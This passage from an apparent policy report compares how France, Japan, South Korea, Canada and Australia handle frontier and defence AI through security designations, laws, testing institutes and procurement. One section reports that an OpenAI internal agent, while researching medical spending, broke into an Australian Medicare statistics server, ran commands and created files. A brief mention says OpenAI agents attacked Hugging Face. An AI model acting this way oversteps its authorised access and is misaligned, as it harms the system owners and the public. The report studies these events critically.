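On 19 June 2026, a week after the American directive on Fable 5, defence minister Catherine Vautrin declared defence AI an "essential security interest" of France. She said the decision raised AI to the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The ministry justified the decision by saying that France had to be ready for a possible major war by 2030. The Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) does not mention the American directive.

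The declaration lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures that EU law allows for such interests. The ministry argued that ordinary tenders rarely combine speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers. Vautrin expected some purchases to take weeks instead of months and hoped to bring in more start-ups. In November the arms procurement agency was also rewriting its standard contracts to require manufacturers to build systems open to AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

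Vautrin came closer to securitization than Kyle had in Munich, because she described a danger to the nation and then set aside ordinary rules. Her decision would probably pass Floyd's test, but it fits the original theory less well because it had already been taken when she announced it.

The ministry limited "defence AI" to AI inside systems that make it possible to use force or to suppress it. Vautrin also had a different threat in mind: she feared fighting a war without enough AI, whereas Burnham, five months later, feared AI itself. Vautrin's exceptional measure therefore makes things easier for AI companies and places no limit on what Mistral may train or publish.

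### INESIA's small footprint

France's counterpart to Britain's AISI is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which the government launched on 31 January 2025. INESIA's purpose is to ensure national security in AI and build public trust, according to LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory and one of its members. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, leads INESIA with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, according to InDiplomacy. AISI began in a technology department, so on paper INESIA was closer to the security services from the start.

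Ministers nevertheless talked about INESIA mostly as a way of getting people to use AI. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, said it would enable people "to use AI in confidence". *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a government dossier on making France an AI power, presents INESIA alongside plans for AI discussion cafés around the country. The dossier also describes it as a first in Europe, which is true only if Britain is excluded.

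INESIA is a federation of four existing bodies: LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a state unit of experts on digital platforms. The government is not known to have published a staff or budget figure for INESIA itself. SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* lists 696 people at ANSSI, but ANSSI mostly protects computer networks. The same report lists 56 at VIGINUM, which tracks foreign interference online, so the SGDSN does run small specialist services with their own staff.

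INESIA's members have done useful work. LNE says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, nearly all of them before INESIA existed. In February 2025 ANSSI presented a paper on cyber risks with 19 foreign partners, which AMIAD and INESIA's other three members also signed. The paper dealt with attacks on AI systems, not attacks that AI models could carry out. INESIA is not known to have published anything like AISI's December 2025 report on what frontier models can do, although assessing those capabilities seems to be much of what a national-security mandate would require.

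In April 2026 the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an official advisory council, responded to Anthropic's announcements about its Mythos model in *IA et cybersécurité* (2026). The council noted that reactions ranged from panic to denial and recalled that attackers and defenders have always competed in cybersecurity. It described the model's abilities in the conditional, which in French marks a claim that the writer hasn't verified. This caution was sensible, but a government that wanted to know whether the claims were true needed somebody who could test the model, and Mistral's existence didn't help with that.

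### How far the nuclear comparison holds

France has pursued independence through a national programme before. In October 1945 Charles de Gaulle's provisional government founded the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) to oversee atomic research for science, industry and defence. France tested its first bomb in 1960. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government had the state electricity company build reactors to a central plan, and within about fifteen years they produced roughly three-quarters of the country's electricity. Those reactors supply the power that Macron offered to investors in 2025.

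The Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a French computer industry, is a closer parallel to AI. De Gaulle's government launched it in 1966 in response to the United States' refusal to let the CEA buy powerful American computers that would have helped it design a hydrogen bomb. The CEA tested a hydrogen bomb two years later, but the new computer company struggled, and in 1976 it merged with a subsidiary of the American company Honeywell. The government could tell the state electricity company to buy French reactors, but the computer company had to win over customers who could choose IBM. Mistral faces the same difficulty with OpenAI and Anthropic.

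The old nuclear institutions also play a part in the AI programme. The CEA can use Mistral's models under the framework agreement. In 2024 the ministry included the CEA's weapons directorate in a plan for future military AI supercomputers. Since 2022 the CEA has also run a classified computing centre that it shares with other defence bodies (CEA, *CCMD*).

But the French state founded, owned and funded the CEA, whereas Mistral belongs to private investors, many of them foreign. The two differ even more in secrecy. Nobody at the CEA could have published a bomb design, but Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, which anyone can download, in Russia as well as in France. According to ITPro, Mistral presents a recent model, nicknamed Le Chonk, as the best open-weight one from outside China. The French state keeps secret the data held on Asgard and the models that AMIAD trains on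 it, which protects what the army knows but leaves the general technology public.

Nuclear independence was never complete either. France built its large series of reactors under a licence from the American company Westinghouse. The CEA's weapons directorate runs its simulation programme on a machine with 477 Nvidia-based computing nodes, according to Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program*. French weapons designers can accept this because chips keep working after their maker stops selling them. Vautrin's ministry set much the same standard for AI when it said it must control the dependences it consents to. A Mistral model on the army's own servers meets that standard, even if American investors own part of Mistral, but a model that runs only in an American data centre does not.

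AMIAD does more than buy commercial products, since it directs Pendragon and adapts models for the armed forces. But it is not known to have trained a frontier model from scratch, so the forces still depend on Mistral for the next generation. Unlike the CEA, which was part of the state and could not refuse to build the bomb, Mistral can let its contract lapse after three years or refuse a particular use, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The ministry would keep the models already on its machines, but AMIAD would have to find its own way to replace them.

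## Japan's case for promotion over control

Japan's government worried that too few people and companies in the country were using AI at all, whereas French ministers worried about who controlled the models France used. The AI law Japan passed in 2025 promotes the technology and contains no penalties. After Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026, Japanese ministers also began to treat the most capable models as a danger, and by late November they had outlined amendments that would add duties, orders and fines.

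### Why falling behind counts as the main risk

Japan's cabinet made its case in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which it adopted that December. Japan's investment in AI trailed that of the major economies and even some smaller ones, and the gap was growing each year. The population was also shrinking, companies invested too little at home and wages had stagnated. The plan presents AI as a way to ease all three problems. It also argues that AI research and everyday use are so closely connected that a country where few people use AI will struggle to develop it.

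According to Cabinet Office slides from July 2026, the working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about a fifth, or 15 million people, in thirty years. Real wages per person had risen by about 3%, compared with about 50% in the United States. The slides cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equal to the work of about 12 million people. That is close to the number of missing workers, but the savings may come in jobs such as bank clerking rather than in those short of staff, such as care work.

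The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's 2026 white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, used stronger language, arguing that Japan's rise or decline depends on how quickly, widely and safely it rebuilds its institutions around AI.

Japan's case for promotion includes safety, partly as a way to get people to use AI. The Cabinet Office says the 2025 law was needed because the country was behind on AI and many people were anxious about the risks. The first plan calls for officials to identify risks promptly to dispel that anxiety.

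But some dangers don't depend on how much AI Japan uses. A criminal abroad can use an American model to attack a Japanese bank even if the bank uses no AI itself. Wider use helps against such attacks only if it gives the bank's defenders better tools.

According to a 2025 paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, Japan's first AI strategy, in 2017, faltered because the government's structures were inconsistent. The second, in 2019, concentrated on research and skilled people, and a revision in April 2022 shifted the focus to putting AI to use. In early 2024 the government signalled that it preferred strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but a year later it chose to promote AI instead.

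### What the AI Promotion Act requires

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls it an "innovation-first" blueprint. The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles, most of which assign duties to the government.

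Article 3(2) of the Act treats national security as a reason to develop more AI. Under it, Japan should keep its own ability to research AI and make its industry more competitive, because the technology matters to both the economy and national security. Another paragraph of the same article covers misuse, naming crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency and other necessary measures. The Act doesn't mention weapons or loss of control.

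Under Article 7 of the Act, businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. Universities and citizens need only try to cooperate. The Act is expected to apply to foreign businesses too, according to Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

Article 16 requires the government to collect information on AI and analyse cases in which its misuse has infringed people's rights. The government can then give guidance and advice, or "take other necessary measures". Suppose a Japanese bank discovers that thieves used an American chatbot to plan a break-in. Officials could study the case, ask the developer for its records and advise it to improve its safeguards. If the developer didn't reply, it would breach its duty to cooperate, but no article lets officials fine it or order it to do anything.

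The Act gives the government more power over public bodies than over companies. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters chaired by the prime minister, with the chief cabinet secretary and the AI minister as deputies and every other minister as a member. The headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies. It can also ask private companies for help, but they can refuse. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI in November 2026, more than a year after Japan had established one by law.

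Japan's guidelines for AI businesses, which date from 2024, are as mild as the Act and are not legally binding. A draft revision asked companies to keep people involved in decisions by AI agents, for instance by getting a customer's consent before an AI system sells them something expensive (The Japan News, *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt*, 2026).

In 2026 the government also relaxed the law on personal data. Companies had needed consent to collect or share sensitive records, such as medical histories, according to The Japan News' *Japan Govt Seeks to Boost AI Development With Looser Data Protection Regulations* (2026). The amendments let companies share personal data without consent if they use it only for AI development and other work that counts as compiling statistics. Breaking these conditions carries penalties, so Japan penalised misuse of training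 data before it had any penalty for releasing a dangerous model.

### Money for chips, computing and Japanese models

In December 2025 some members of the government's expert panel asked it to set targets for investment in AI, but officials answered that it was too early, according to The Japan News' *Japanese Govt Plans to Double Staff Tasked with Checking AI Safety* (2025). On 19 December Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her AI minister, Kimi Onoda, to add targets by summer 2026, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper.

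The Japanese cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* on 14 July 2026. The plan cites projections for combined public and private investment by fiscal 2040, apparently ¥23.1 trillion for AI built for particular industries, ¥10.5 trillion for AI in robots and other machines, and ¥68 trillion for semiconductors. Most of the money would have to come from companies.

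Actual budgets were much smaller. A supplementary budget in late 2025 included ¥189.5 billion (about $1.2 billion) for developing and using AI, according to Mynavi News' *【総務省】AIの安全性確保へ指針案* (2026). Yoshimasa Hayashi, the communications minister, said Japan needed trustworthy AI that correctly understood Japanese culture and history, partly to avoid relying too heavily on foreign models.

The economy ministry has supported Japanese models since February 2024 through GENIAC, a programme that helps developers pay for computing power for training. Early recipients included the University of Tokyo, the start-up Sakana AI and a subsidiary of Preferred Networks. Their models were small by American standards. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a far larger plan, worth about ¥1 trillion over five years, for a new company involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks. The company would build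 a model with around a trillion parameters, a size associated with frontier models, though size alone wouldn't make it as capable as the best American ones.

By spring 2025 the government had approved up to ¥1.72 trillion for the chipmaker Rapidus, about nine times the AI money in the supplementary budget. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, backed Rapidus in 2022, and it plans to mass-produce some of the world's most advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027. In November 2025 the economy ministry set out plans to bring total government support to about ¥2.9 trillion and to hold a "golden share", which would let it veto important decisions.

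State control of a chip factory falls short of state ownership of AI, because any developer could buy the chips Rapidus makes. The company also faces the problem that caused France's Plan Calcul to fail. The government can pay for the factory, but Rapidus still has to win customers who could order from TSMC in Taiwan.

The second plan's overall aim is open "AI Sovereignty", which has two parts. The first part is autonomy, so that no single country or company can cut Japan off. GENAI, a government system available to 180,000 public employees, is supposed to work without relying on any one model. The other part is indispensability, which means making things other countries need, such as chip materials and manufacturing equipment. Kendall made the same argument for Britain, using Arm as the example, but Japan has many more supply-chain companies to bargain with.

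### Security laws that could reach AI

Japan had been building another set of controls under the name of economic security. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 has four parts, covering supplies of critical goods, equipment in essential infrastructure, research on important technologies, and secret patents.

In practice, the supply rules apply to AI because they cover semiconductors and cloud services. In April 2024 the economy ministry used these security rules to offer five companies up to ¥72.5 billion to expand AI computing, most of it to Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud provider. The first AI plan also names the Act as a source of support for AI investment.

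The other parts could restrict AI but have had less to do with frontier models. Operators in sectors such as electricity and finance must notify the government before they install important equipment or outsource its maintenance, and ministers can order changes. An operator that built an American model into a control system might have to go through this screening. The rules on secret patents would rarely matter, since developers keep model weights private and don't file patents on them.

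A separate law on security clearances took effect in May 2025. Under it, officials investigate people, with their consent, before letting them see sensitive economic information that the government holds and has designated. An engineer at a Japanese AI company would need a clearance to study a classified report on weaknesses in the power grid. The law would not require one for work on the company's own model, however powerful, so it could apply to frontier AI only through information the government held.

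The active cyber-defence law, also passed in May 2025, lets the government analyse certain communications data for signs of attack. Police and the armed forces can break into an attacker's server and disable it, normally with an independent body's approval. They could presumably do this to a server running hostile AI agents. But the law places no duties on a developer merely because someone used its model in an attack.

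The defence ministry's guidelines of June 2025 apply to AI only in the research and development of military equipment. Officials sort projects by risk and review the riskier ones for legal and technical problems. The ministry won't develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. The guidelines would cover a frontier model if the ministry built it into a weapon, but not if the same model were sold to an office.

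### How Japan got access to Mythos

Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 but limited it to about 50 organisations because of its hacking abilities. Japan's government sought access. On 12 May the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the country's government and companies would have Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026).

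Officials and the three largest banks met in a working group two days later. The next day, an Anthropic executive promised full cooperation to Masaaki Taira, who led the ruling party's work on cybersecurity (Jiji Press, *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*, 2026). On 22 May the financial regulator urged banks to prepare for attacks by such models and told them to consider shutting down their own systems if nothing else would stop an attack.

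Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June. Katayama said that the Japanese government and several banks were among them and that Japan was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026).

Japan therefore obtained access eight weeks after Mythos appeared. The arrangement did not entitle it to the next model, Mythos 5, and ten days later the American directive barred foreigners from using that model. More than 100 trusted US organisations were the first to regain access, as The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports. There is no public account of whether Japanese users lost anything they already had.

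Takaichi told the AI headquarters on 10 July that highly capable AI would strengthen the nation but might also be misused for cyberattacks. The second plan followed four days later and adds a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield. The government will use frontier models to look for flaws in its own critical systems and will send alerts to infrastructure operators. Banks and other financial firms are to go first, and other industries will follow their example. Asia Today's *'해킹하는 AI' 등장 日 비상*, drawing on the newspaper Mainichi, presents the plan as a move away from relying on companies to regulate themselves.

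The plan also enlarges the role of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which the government set up in 2024. J-AISI tests models and writes guidance, and is now also supposed to examine frontier models in advance for dangers to national security, assess their hacking abilities and collect reports of incidents. In December 2025 it had only about 30 staff, and the government intended to double that number immediately. In the July plan, the government was still promising to recruit specialists. Like its British counterpart, J-AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model.

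### The amendments of November 2026

A government working group began reviewing the AI Promotion Act on 28 October and produced an outline of amendments on 18 November. According to *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the group admitted in the outline that some companies had refused to cooperate with studies under Article 16, but didn't name them. The government's strategy panel outlined a bill on 27 November, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

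| | Act of 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No specific duties | Providers of the most capable services must guard against serious misuse |
| Information | A general duty to cooperate | Providers must report serious harm and answer official requests |
| Official response | Guidance and advice | A recommendation, then an order |
| Penalty | None | For ignoring an order or a request for a report |
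| Entry to premises | None | Officials will consider whether they need it |

The government calls these penalties indirect. If the developer in the bank example had weak safeguards, officials would first recommend a correction. If the developer ignored the recommendation without a good reason, they could issue an order, and they could punish the developer only if it disobeyed that order. The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum fine of ¥100 million, about $627,000, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), but the official text includes no figure. The EU's maximum for a model provider is at least €15 million. A fine of the size Nikkei reported would have little effect on OpenAI, although the company might lose Japanese customers if it publicly defied an order.

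Anthropic's Japanese arm had told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and that it supported clear rules for frontier developers. Google had warned against rigid rules and opposed duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer owned by SoftBank, had wanted foreign companies to face the same rules, because otherwise the burden would fall on domestic developers. Each company had a commercial reason for its position. The outline gives each of them some of what it wanted by concentrating on the most capable services, covering foreign providers and promising to protect trade secrets.

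The working group considered it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the national policy of encouraging both. The new duties would cover services that could play a central part in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Providers might also have to check the identity of people who use AI with strong hacking abilities.

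The bill would cover a service only if it had enough users in Japan. This threshold makes sense for a national law, since companies need to know when it applies, but it matches the danger poorly. An attacker in another country could use a model with almost no Japanese customers, and its provider would have no duties under the law. The government plans to hold a public consultation and then send the bill to the Diet in 2027, so none of these duties was in force by early December 2026.

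### Whether economic security amounted to securitization

The 2025 Act supports the view that Japan did not securitize AI. It mentions national security but calls for research, skills and wider use, and the Diet passed it through the ordinary legislative process. Even the outline of November 2026 leaves companies free to train any model they like.

The opposing view is that the government had already treated AI as a security matter through its economic security policy. "Autonomy" and "indispensability" are terms from that policy, and Onoda was minister for economic security as well as for AI. The ruling party's claim that AI will decide the nation's rise or decline also comes close to the language of survival. As with Vautrin in France, though, the fear is of having too little AI, and the proposed remedy is to build and use more.

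As with the EU's plans for chips and cloud services, Japan's policy is securitization in Mügge's loose sense but not in Buzan's. The timing also counts against applying Buzan's definition. The Diet passed the Economic Security Promotion Act six months before ChatGPT's release, when the main concerns were supply chains and infrastructure. AI later benefited from a policy that treated chips and cloud services as security matters, but nobody had designed it to contain dangerous models.

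The response to Mythos is better evidence. Ministers and regulators described a specific threat to banks and infrastructure and acted on it within weeks. The same fear is behind the first penalties in Japan's AI law. This response probably meets Floyd's test, but it also weakens the original argument for promotion, because the government, which had warned most about using too little AI, was now telling banks to prepare to switch off their computers.

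## Canada, Australia and South Korea

South Korea had already imposed duties on AI developers similar to those Japanese officials outlined in November 2026. Canada had tried to pass an AI law and failed. Australia's government had decided against one, then reversed that decision after an American company's AI agent broke into a government website.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act promotes AI by supporting research, data centres and skills, as Japan's law does. But it also requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as healthcare and lending.

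The duties on very large models begin at 10^26 computing operations in training, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. The developer of a model above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, prepare for safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. A government decree added further conditions for these duties to apply, and the ministry said in January that no model yet met them all.

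If officials suspect a breach of the Act, they can demand documents, enter the company's premises and order it to stop or correct the breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines. The fine that Nikkei reported for Japan, itself modest, would be about thirty times larger.

South Korea's Act, like the EU's, has an exemption for defence and national security, which applies to AI developed and used only for those purposes. The Korean exemption seems narrower than the EU's, whose final text dropped the word "developed". Read literally, the Korean law would still cover a commercial chatbot bought by an army, because the chatbot wasn't developed for defence. But a presidential decree specifies which systems qualify, so the government can decide whether the systems it wants to use are exempt.

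South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. The country's AI Basic Act gives the Safety Institute a legal basis, which Britain's AISI lacks, but the science ministry holds the power to investigate companies.

### The competition to build a Korean model

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to build a national AI model. They were to share about 530 billion won ($380 million) in support, including computing power, data and help with hiring. The target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry planned to eliminate teams in regular rounds until two remained.

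In the first round, in January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, the country's best-known AI developer. Naver had used an image-processing component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the judges decided that its model was not independent enough. The ministry also eliminated NC AI and later admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, as a fourth team.

The judges had a reason to be strict, since the aim was to learn to train a model without foreign help. But the rule did little to protect the country against being cut off, because Alibaba can't switch off weights that others already hold. It also penalised a practice that saves developers time and money. France, by contrast, backs Mistral without making independence from foreign components a condition of its army contract.

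The state pays for the competition and chooses the winners, so it has more influence than a customer would. But private companies build the models for general purposes and keep them, so the competition is not a state programme for military use.

South Korea's clearest security measure on AI came in February 2025, when the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and other bodies blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on work computers, mostly for fear that it would leak sensitive information. The Atomic Energy Acts worked the other way, by denying domestic nuclear technology to other countries.

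### Canada's computing programme and Cohere

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The bill would have regulated high-impact systems, with large fines for the worst offences. From 2023, developers could sign a voluntary code of conduct. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. His successor, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first AI minister. Solomon put adoption and growth ahead of regulation and declined to reintroduce the bill unchanged. Canada is not known to have passed a replacement by early December 2026.

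The lapsed Canadian bill had a security exclusion for products and activities under the control of the defence minister or the two main intelligence agencies. This exclusion depended on who controlled a system, while the European and Korean ones depend on its purpose, so Canadian officials would have had less to argue about when deciding whether it applied.

Canada has budgeted far more for AI computing than for AI safety. The 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million over five years for a safety institute. The government split the computing money among private data centres, public supercomputers and a fund to help smaller companies buy processing time. The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 and mostly funds and carries out research. In November 2025, Carney's first budget added more than C$900 million for public AI infrastructure.

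The best-known beneficiary is Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019 that trains its own language models and sells them to businesses and governments. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. The American company CoreWeave was to run it, so Cohere would still depend on a foreign operator.

Cohere signed a memorandum with the Canadian government in August 2025 on using its AI in the public service. Its models have reached defence customers through Palantir, an American company that supplies data software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In January 2026 Cohere signed an agreement on AI for ships and submarines with Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder then bidding to build Canada's next submarines. This defence work resembles Mistral's, but Canada is not known to have signed anything with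 Cohere like Mistral's framework agreement with the French armed forces.

Canada's main security restriction on AI applies to universities. Since May 2024 the federal research councils have refused grants for work that advances listed sensitive technologies, including AI, if a researcher on the project is affiliated with any of about a hundred named institutions that the government links to foreign military or security bodies. Most of these institutions are Chinese. This vetting is mild because it covers only people who want public money. An engineer at Cohere can work on the company's best model without the government asking about past employers.

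### Australia's policy before the intrusion

Australia gave up the idea of a separate AI law in December 2025. According to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025), ministers said existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. They set aside A$29.9 million ($19.5 million) for an AI Safety Institute, which would open in early 2026 to monitor and test new systems. In May 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, was still defending the lack of a single AI regulator on the grounds that AI would be embedded in "every single part of our economy", as quoted in MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026).

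Australian security officials had taken AI seriously for some time. In February 2025 the government banned DeepSeek from federal devices on national-security grounds. Its largest security spending on computing was for a top-secret cloud, announced in 2024, for which it planned to pay Amazon at least A$2 billion. Australia is not known to have a publicly funded programme to build a national frontier model.

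The Australian Government's first protective-security advisory of 2026 warned departments of a "vulnerability storm", because frontier models make old software flaws easier to exploit. The *Policy Advisory* told departments to fix known weaknesses and outdated systems. They didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to the passage quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Japan's ministers, by contrast, lobbied for access to Mythos.

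On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber agencies, including Canada's and Australia's, jointly warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) urged leaders to act at once. At the time, nobody in the Australian government knew that an AI agent had broken into one of its servers three days earlier.

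### What the agent did in June 2026

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

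The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that other federal and state data collections were also affected.

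OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

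OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. But the government was also slow, and that matters for the law it now plans, because requiring quick reports achieves little if officials check for them only once a day.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion on 24 September and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*, 2026). It was far from clear what those could be, because computer-crime laws usually require that a person intended to break in, and nobody had.

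### The hearing and the planned regulator

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on 6 October, where he apologised again and said staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a law on reporting such breaches, and acknowledged that it was up to them whether to tell a government, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

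Six days later the committee wrote to Albanese. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

The Australian government published its plan on 10 November, after a separate review by its agencies. It intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would set mandatory standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to manage serious risks, keep their models secure during development and use, allow independent tests, and quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety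 regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). A new regulator would impose penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would do the testing.

The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, under several of which officials need only consider a measure. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no duty to report incidents and set no start date for reporting. One option is a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would be guilty if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the harm. Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery.

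Such an offence would fit the Medicare case well but would probably come too late to apply to it. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models.

### Whether harm moved policy towards security

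The intrusion is a useful test of whether harm pushes governments from regulation towards security measures, because a frontier developer's agent had harmed Australia directly and Australia's earlier policy is on record. If harm does have this effect, one would expect Australia to have responded with secrecy, restrictions on access or new powers for its intelligence agencies.

Australia responded mostly with regulation. In May a minister had defended having no single AI regulator, but within seven weeks of the disclosure the prime minister had promised one. The standards would be public, apply to all frontier companies and come through an ordinary bill. The government gave the testing to an institute inside the industry department. It is not known to have adopted the committee's proposal to give security agencies early access, which would have been the clearest move towards treating AI as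 a security matter. The proposal would also have bound few developers, because Australia had refused OpenAI and Anthropic a copyright exemption for training, which gave them less reason to train there.

The Home Affairs department then ordered a government-wide search for vulnerable computer systems by March 2027, and the government withheld the full review, apparently for national-security reasons. Both measures protect the government's computers, and neither restricts anyone's AI models.

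Ministers' language also became more alarmed, but mostly about dangers other than the one raised by the Medicare case. On 27 October the Australian Signals Directorate called AI an "unprecedented" threat and named hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). A month later Foreign Minister Penny Wong said AI made foreign interference "faster, cheaper, and more difficult to detect", as quoted in UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

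One intrusion can't settle the general question. Albanese called its direct effects minor, and the company responsible was from an allied country, apologised and asked for a reporting law. The response might have been very different if an agent had shut down hospitals or been sent by a hostile government. The intrusion wasn't the only influence either. Parliament had set up its committee in August, before the government knew about the Medicare intrusion but after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Still, the reversal on a regulator came so quickly that the intrusion probably caused much of it.

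### The closest match for each country

South Korea's approach most resembles Japan's. Both countries have a basic law that promotes AI and sets light penalties, and both pay private companies to build domestic models. South Korea's law also excludes defence, as the EU's does. South Korea gave officials powers to enter premises and issue orders while Japan was still discussing such powers.

Canada's approach is closest to France's, because it has put most of its AI funding into computing and supports a national developer that sells to government and defence customers. The two countries are less alike in their military use of AI, and Canada has no equivalent of the EU law that binds the French developer Mistral.

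Until September 2026 Australia's approach resembled Britain's on a smaller scale, with a testing institute, active cyber agencies and no AI law. Its November plan is closer to the EU's approach because it would make published duties, outside testing and fines a condition of access to the market. A possible offence of failing to prevent harm would go further than any known proposal from the four larger allies. But the bill was not due until 2027, so the resemblance to the EU depends on Albanese's promises. The existing law, which his ministers defended in May, remains in force.

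## Whether countries that depend on American models could have gone further

Australia's planned standards, like most rules that American allies have written for frontier AI, would mostly apply to models trained in the United States. This raises an objection to judging those allies by the nuclear standard. Congress could take ownership of plutonium in 1946 because the plutonium was on American soil, but no British or Japanese minister could do the same with Claude's weights. The allies may have chosen mild policies because they lacked the technology, whatever they thought of the danger.

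Three episodes in 2026 support the objection. In each, an ally wanted an American model, and the model's developer or the White House decided whether the ally got it.

### The loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

British officials had seen both models before Anthropic released them. On 16 June, four days after Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to switch them off, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access, according to the Lords record. That access had helped officials warn British companies about the models' abilities, but it gave Britain no right to keep using them. When a peer asked about getting the controls lifted, the minister said that the government was in touch with Washington and that it wasn't for her to discuss American export decisions.

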